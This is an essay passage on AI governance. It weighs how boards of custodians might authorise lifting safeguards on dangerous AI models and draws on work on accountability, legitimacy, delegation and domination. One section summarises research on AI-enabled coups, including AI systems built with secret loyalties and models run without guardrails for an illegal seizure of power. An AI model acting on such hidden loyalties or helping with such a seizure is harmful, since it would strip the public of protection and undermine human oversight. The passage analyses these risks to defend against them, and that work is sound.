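Suppose the five-member board had unanimously approved the biodefence laboratory's request and the results had then leaked. All five members could give true accounts of what they had done, even though nobody had inspected the laboratory's building. The safety institute's member had assessed the model but not the laboratory. The judge had compared the application with the charter and trusted the science. The university's virologist had examined the science and assumed somebody else had inspected the building. The members from the developer and the civil-society group had relied on the virologist.

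Thompson (2014) notes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who "take responsibility" for a government failure usually suffer little for it, and that the gesture tends to end the search for whoever made the mistakes.

The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, one of Thompson's cases, deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its ten members came from both parties, and a co-chair later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Their report put most emphasis on a general "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that anyone redesigning the agencies needed to know which officials had failed to share information, and why. A custody board investigating its own mistake would have a similar reason to be vague, because its members would have to go on working together.

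A threshold also gives each custodian an excuse that a lone official lacks. When four of five custodians approve a request that needed three, each of the four can truthfully say it would have passed without her. If each custodian approves a justified request with probability 0.6, as in the earlier examples, about half of the requests that pass under a 3-of-5 rule have four or five approvals. A forged letter that fools every custodian would usually get all five approvals.

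Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because every member of the group could use it, which would leave nobody responsible. He counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient actions. By that test, all four custodians helped to cause the unlocking. But this moral test carries no penalty, and the custodians' four separate employers might each accept the excuse. When one company decided alone, the public at least knew which company to blame.

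### A weaker standard where democracy is missing

The sceptic's first premise, that the public must authorise the decision-makers, may be too strict for institutions that span many countries. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule. They think demanding worldwide democracy is unrealistic, because there is no global electorate, no structure through which it could vote, and no agreement that there should be one. They propose a less demanding standard with three main criteria.

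- The institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals.

An institution can meet these criteria to different degrees, and one that meets more of them more fully has a stronger claim to support. Outsiders must also be able to check whether it meets them. The institution has to justify its more consequential policies in public, and people must be able to challenge the terms of its accountability for them, including whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds the necessary information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, in which case a buyer may reasonably assume the worst.

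An international panel of custodians could try to meet this standard. It would fail the first criterion if it repeatedly unlocked models for police forces that used them to hunt down dissidents. It would fail the third if it promised equal treatment and then approved its founders' customers first. Buchanan and Keohane cite research on a similar failing at the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s enforced its lending conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons.

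The standard would be most useful to people living across the border from the biodefence laboratory, because Buchanan and Keohane want global institutions to correct democracies' tendency to disregard foreigners' interests.

The sceptic has a good reply when a scheme operates within one country. Buchanan and Keohane relax the democratic requirement because global democracy is unavailable, but the US Congress could pass a law on lifting safeguards and has not done so. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, which describes neither the United States nor Britain.

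Even under the weaker standard, Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it. A treaty among such states could provide that consent, but a contract among five developers could not. The first premise therefore needs an exception for some international schemes, though the exception offers little help to a private board in a working democracy.

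### Stewards until there is a law

Developers can instead argue that they are making the decision only until a legislature takes it over. Models with dangerous abilities already exist, and somebody has to decide now whether a hospital's security team may use one. Waiting for a law is also a choice, because it leaves the default in place for everyone. OpenAI's unease about deciding centrally who may defend themselves is consistent with this argument, as is Anthropic's drafting of legislation. However, neither company has publicly proposed a law that would take away its power to choose approved users.

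A caretaker government makes a similar claim. In many parliamentary countries, ministers stay in office after an election until their successors are ready. By convention they keep public services running but avoid big appointments, contracts and policies that would bind the next government. Developers have a somewhat weaker claim, since voters once chose the ministers, but the comparison suggests how a steward should behave.

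On this view, a developer should prefer server-side permissions that expire to weight keys that nobody can revoke. It should publish its criteria, announce changes to them, and keep records of approvals and refusals that a successor could use. It should also accept outside review without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic does some of this, since its approvals depend on permissions it can withdraw, but it took its list of decision factors off its programme page.

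Stewards may also be tempted to delay or shape their own replacement. A developer that drafts a law on dangerous models knows more about them than most legislators do, and its draft may be useful. But the developer also has a commercial interest in which powers the law leaves to developers. Legislators should treat the draft as evidence from an interested party, even if the developer sincerely wants a law.

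The steward's claim is a reason to tolerate a decision-maker for a while. Sensible drivers follow a passer-by who directs traffic after a crash, but if he is still there a month later, they will want to know who appointed him. A developer's case similarly weakens with every month that the developer could have asked elected representatives for a mandate and did not.

The same applies to the officials who joined these decisions in 2026. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes an early stage in which the American administration has no specific legal authority but tells developers it wants to be involved, and they oblige. He thinks parts of each improvised arrangement tend to remain, even though the officials' moves are neither malicious nor part of a master plan. An interim measure with no end date can become permanent without anyone voting for it.

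### When a democracy may delegate

The second premise, that the public has not authorised the custodians, is true of the current proposals. A legislature could change that, because democracies regularly give power to unelected officials. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book about central banks and regulators, Tucker (2018) considers when democracies may do so. Voters angry about a failure can dismiss the government and keep their faith in the system of government, but they can't dismiss an independent central banker, so independent institutions need some other claim on their trust.

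In his essay for The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker points out that expertise alone does not justify delegating a decision, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He argues that the best reason to delegate is to make a promise credible. Politicians seeking popularity today may abandon a policy that most people support over the longer run, while an official whose reputation depends on carrying out that policy has less reason to do so.

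Unlocking involves temptations of this kind. A developer may want to please a large customer before the end of the quarter, and a minister may want to please an intelligence agency or a firm in a marginal constituency. An independent custodian with a clear mandate could be better able to resist both temptations.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the seven criteria from Tucker's book. He wrote them for bodies such as central banks, so applying them to custodians takes some judgement.

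| Delegate only if | Authorised security testing | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes, for instance by allowing tests to which the network's owner has consented | Difficult, because success means preventing a rare disaster |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Probably | People want to prevent pandemics but disagree about which research is worth the risk |
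| There is a problem of keeping to a settled policy | Yes, because customers and agencies will press for exceptions | Yes, and years without an accident may encourage laxity |
| The tools are likely to work, and outside experts can judge them | Partly, since open-weight models erode the restriction | Uncertain, and few experts are independent |
| The body will not make big choices about values, distribution or political power | Mostly, if the law deals separately with government applicants | No, unless the law first settles which work it permits |
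| The legislature can oversee the body and the policy | Yes, with regular figures and access to the log | Yes, through a committee with security clearance |
| Public esteem can help to keep officials to their task | Plausible | Plausible |

Custody for security testing comes fairly close to meeting the criteria, but custody for biology does not, mainly because the custodians would have to decide whose safety to risk for whose benefit. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) observes that when Congress gives an agency conflicting goals, it "merely relocates" the underlying dispute. A law that told custodians to balance medical progress against public safety would do the same. Tucker distinguishes legitimacy problems that better design could fix from those it could not. Custody for security testing has the first kind, and custody for some biology might too, once a legislature had settled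 the contested choices.

The form of the goal also matters. Tucker wants a body with several goals to rank them in strict order of priority. For custodians, the obvious order would put safety first and useful work second, but every unlocking carries some risk, so a custodian who followed that order literally would refuse everything. His approach to banking suggests a better rule. He would have politicians set or approve a standard for how resilient the financial system should be, and the agency would work to it. A legislature could likewise set the maximum risk it will accept for each kind of work and tell custodians to approve requests that fall below it.

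Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Tucker criticises bank supervision as a "trust us" regime because supervisors say they cannot publish a bank's condition, so nobody can judge their work until a bank fails. Custodians could seldom publish a hospital's security flaws or a laboratory's methods while the work was under way. They could still publish their criteria, how many requests they approved and refused, and how long decisions took, and release the reasons for individual decisions after a delay.

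Tucker does want power spread across a committee, whose members would have one vote each, serve long, staggered terms, and deliberate before they vote. More than one elected politician should have to agree to each appointment, so that nobody can fill the committee with allies. A five-member board created by statute could follow these rules. The sceptic can accept all of this, because the board's authority would come from the statute, and a single director who met the same criteria would have the same authority.

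### Named approvals and shared reasons

The third premise is that combining unaccountable vetoes creates no accountability. Buchanan and Keohane identify three elements of accountability: standards, information and sanctions. A group of custodians can at least improve the information.

In the case of the leak at the biodefence laboratory, a log could have required a separate signature for each task. One custodian would have signed for the model assessment, another for the science and a third for the building inspection. It would then have been clear before the vote that nobody had inspected the building.

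This follows Thompson's advice to be precise about what each person is responsible for. After an oil spill, he notes, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for all the environmental harm, but possible to find who neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves gaps in individual responsibility. Braham and van Hees later distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. With a good log, some cases that would have been responsibility voids could become cases of fragmented responsibility.

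Fragments still leave a gap if every custodian does her own task well but the system as a whole is badly designed. Thompson would therefore appoint named overseers to look for such defects and correct them or recommend changes. He admits the irony of adding more hands to solve a problem of too many hands, but the overseers would have precisely defined duties. An overseer needs both independence and inside knowledge, and these conflict. Someone who has worked with the developer's engineers for years will hear about problems early but may be reluctant to embarrass them.

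A group may also produce reasons for its decisions, because a custodian who needs two other votes has to persuade somebody, while an official deciding alone can approve a request on a hunch. Tucker values committee voting partly because it reveals disagreement and discourages members from replacing the legislature's goals with their own. If the university's virologist dissents in writing because nobody has inspected the building, an auditor will know to look into the missing inspection.

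This benefit depends on how the group works. Custodians might trade votes, or each might read the file less carefully because four others are reading it. The board could require every member to record a provisional view, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. That would make it easier to spot when members copy each other's opinions, though each decision would take longer.

The sceptic can reply that even an excellent log has no effect if nobody outside the board may read it or act on it. Five custodians could write careful reasons, file them in a safe and keep their posts after a disaster. Mutual checking produces information and perhaps better decisions, but someone outside the board must have the power to question and dismiss the custodians. The third premise is too strong if it means that combining custodians contributes nothing to accountability, but it is right that combining them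 does not by itself make them answer to the public.

### Divided power as protection

People whom an unlocked model could harm may care more about whether anyone can stop a corrupt custodian than about who authorised one. Sharing the key can help stop a corrupt custodian even if it adds no legitimacy. At a Thor missile base, the British officer's key protected nearby villagers from a launch ordered by Washington alone, whether or not they had voted for him to hold it.

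James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, distinguished a government's authority from protection against its abuse. In 1788 he wrote in the *Federalist* that putting all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was tyranny, even if those who held it were elected. He considered dependence on the people the primary control on government. He called separate branches that could resist one another "auxiliary precautions", needed because the primary control sometimes fails.

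Madison also thought that each branch needed the means and the personal motive to resist the others. This is the political version of the effective threshold. If the same minister can reappoint all five custodians, each has the means to refuse him because each holds a share, but has very little motive to do so.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a further reason to divide power. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but has to keep the master in a good mood. On this account, people are less free when their safety depends on one company's good intentions, even if the company behaves well. A second, independent veto reduces that dependence because the company can no longer lift the safeguards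 alone.

Giving several custodians each a veto over unlocking protects only some people from domination. It helps strangers whom a wrongful unlocking might harm, because more custodians must consent. But a small testing firm may be worse off, because it must satisfy several bodies instead of one, and under a unanimity rule any of them can refuse it for a bad reason. High thresholds therefore strengthen the bias towards leaving safeguards in place and give the firm no protection against arbitrary refusal.

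Pettit's remedy also covers the firm. He wants laws that officials cannot bend at will, and procedures through which people can contest what officials do to them. For requests to lift a safeguard, that would mean published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and an appeal. A scheme could divide the power to approve among several custodians and still let one outside body overturn an unjustified refusal, though it might exclude requests involving the most dangerous biology from appeal.

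### Preventing a seizure of power

The danger of domination is greatest if somebody could use an unlocked model to take over a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). Past coups needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep ministries running, and some of them could refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove much of that obstacle.

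The paper identifies three risk factors. An organisation's leaders might build AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust. Or a small group might have exclusive access to unmatched abilities in areas such as strategy, weapons development or persuasion.

Safeguards bear directly on the first of these. A model that refuses to help with an illegal seizure of power provides some of the protection that a soldier's refusal would have provided, but without that safeguard it would help whoever controlled it. The paper therefore recommends that developers prevent unauthorised access to models without guardrails, with security strong enough to stop even the company's own senior executives. It also recommends giving several independent parties access to advanced capabilities, so that no small group gets too far ahead.

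These recommendations can conflict. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, applies the argument to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. It warns that restricting access leaves a few private actors to decide who gets a strategically important technology and who can prepare against it. Limiting access keeps the model from many potential attackers but gives the approved users, and the company that selects them, an advantage over everyone else.

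Custodians can reduce the conflict by setting different thresholds for different safeguards. Many independent defenders can benefit from a model that finds flaws in software, and giving it to only one of them would create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. But almost nobody has a legitimate need for a model that will help plan a coup. Testers may need to measure whether it could, but they can do so in an isolated environment for a limited time. A high threshold for lifting that safeguard therefore deprives the public of very little.

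A shared key protects against a coup only if the likely plotters cannot control it, and they are unusually powerful. If a president can dismiss three of five custodians, or the developer's chief executive can run the model without the key, requiring several custodians to agree stops only less powerful plotters. The scheme would need custodians who answer to neither the president nor the chief executive, and inspectors who can detect an unlocked model on the developer's servers.

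Leicht worries in particular that a government could use advanced AI to watch competing developers and preserve its own control, so an emergency restriction might persist. He expects governments to take more control and wants that control divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. That weakens a developer's veto as a defence against the government.

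The sceptic's argument does not defeat this case for shared custody, because custodians can block a coup without having democratic authority. But a body given power to prevent a coup could later use it for other purposes, and the public would need a way to stop it. The need for protection is a reason to accept a narrow veto over a few dangerous uses, but it does not give custodians a general right to decide what research or security work a country should permit.

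### Legislators and citizens as custodians

If shared custody lacks democratic authority, a share of the key could go to people with a better claim to represent the public, such as a committee of elected legislators. But the other custodians could outvote the committee, just as they could outvote a judge with one share, and they would be no more accountable than before.

Giving the committee a veto over every request would make its consent matter, but members might favour a laboratory in their own district or refuse a company that had criticised them. They would also be poor judges of a mistake they had helped to make. In the United States, the veto would probably be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress could not overturn the executive's decision to suspend a man's deportation, and a committee veto over individual customers would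 face the same objection.

A legislature can do more for legitimacy by writing the rules and watching how custodians apply them. The American Interest reports Tucker's view that the political authority should set out how it will monitor an agency, and object publicly and explicitly when it thinks the agency is failing. For international bodies, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that independent groups gather and interpret information while legislatures impose the consequences. Security researchers could similarly compare refusals across applicants and report suspicious patterns to the committee.

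Secrecy would limit even this. Before the 2013 leak about the collection of Americans' phone records, Senator Ron Wyden knew that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law. He warned publicly that citizens would be angry if they learned of it, but he could not disclose it. An oversight committee for unlocking would need the power to publish the custodians' rules and interpretations, with technical details removed. Otherwise, voters could not judge the committee's work either.

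A citizens' panel would be made up of members of the public, usually chosen by lottery. They would have no commercial stake and no election to win, and they might ask the specialists basic questions that nobody else had thought to ask. But other citizens would not have chosen them and could not vote them out. Jurors are in much the same position, and people accept their verdicts because the law defines the question they must answer, sets the procedure and allows appeals.

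Small panels are also unreliable samples of the public. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a random panel of twelve has a 28% chance of including none of its members (0.9¹²). A panel of 100 would almost certainly include some, but it could hardly meet every time a security firm wanted access within days. Its members would also have to read hazardous biology material or undergo security vetting, and vetting would make the panel less representative.

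Citizens are better placed to consider the general rules. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which discussed the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion, among other subjects. The assembly recommended changes but had no authority to make them. A parliamentary committee examined its recommendations, and the final decision went to voters, about two-thirds of whom approved a constitutional amendment in 2018.

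A similar assembly could consider which virology research is worth the risk, how much danger neighbours should bear, and whether the government's own laboratories should face a stricter test. It would not need a share of the key. The legislature would have to reply publicly by a fixed date and vote on any change to the law. The custodians would then apply the law to individual requests.
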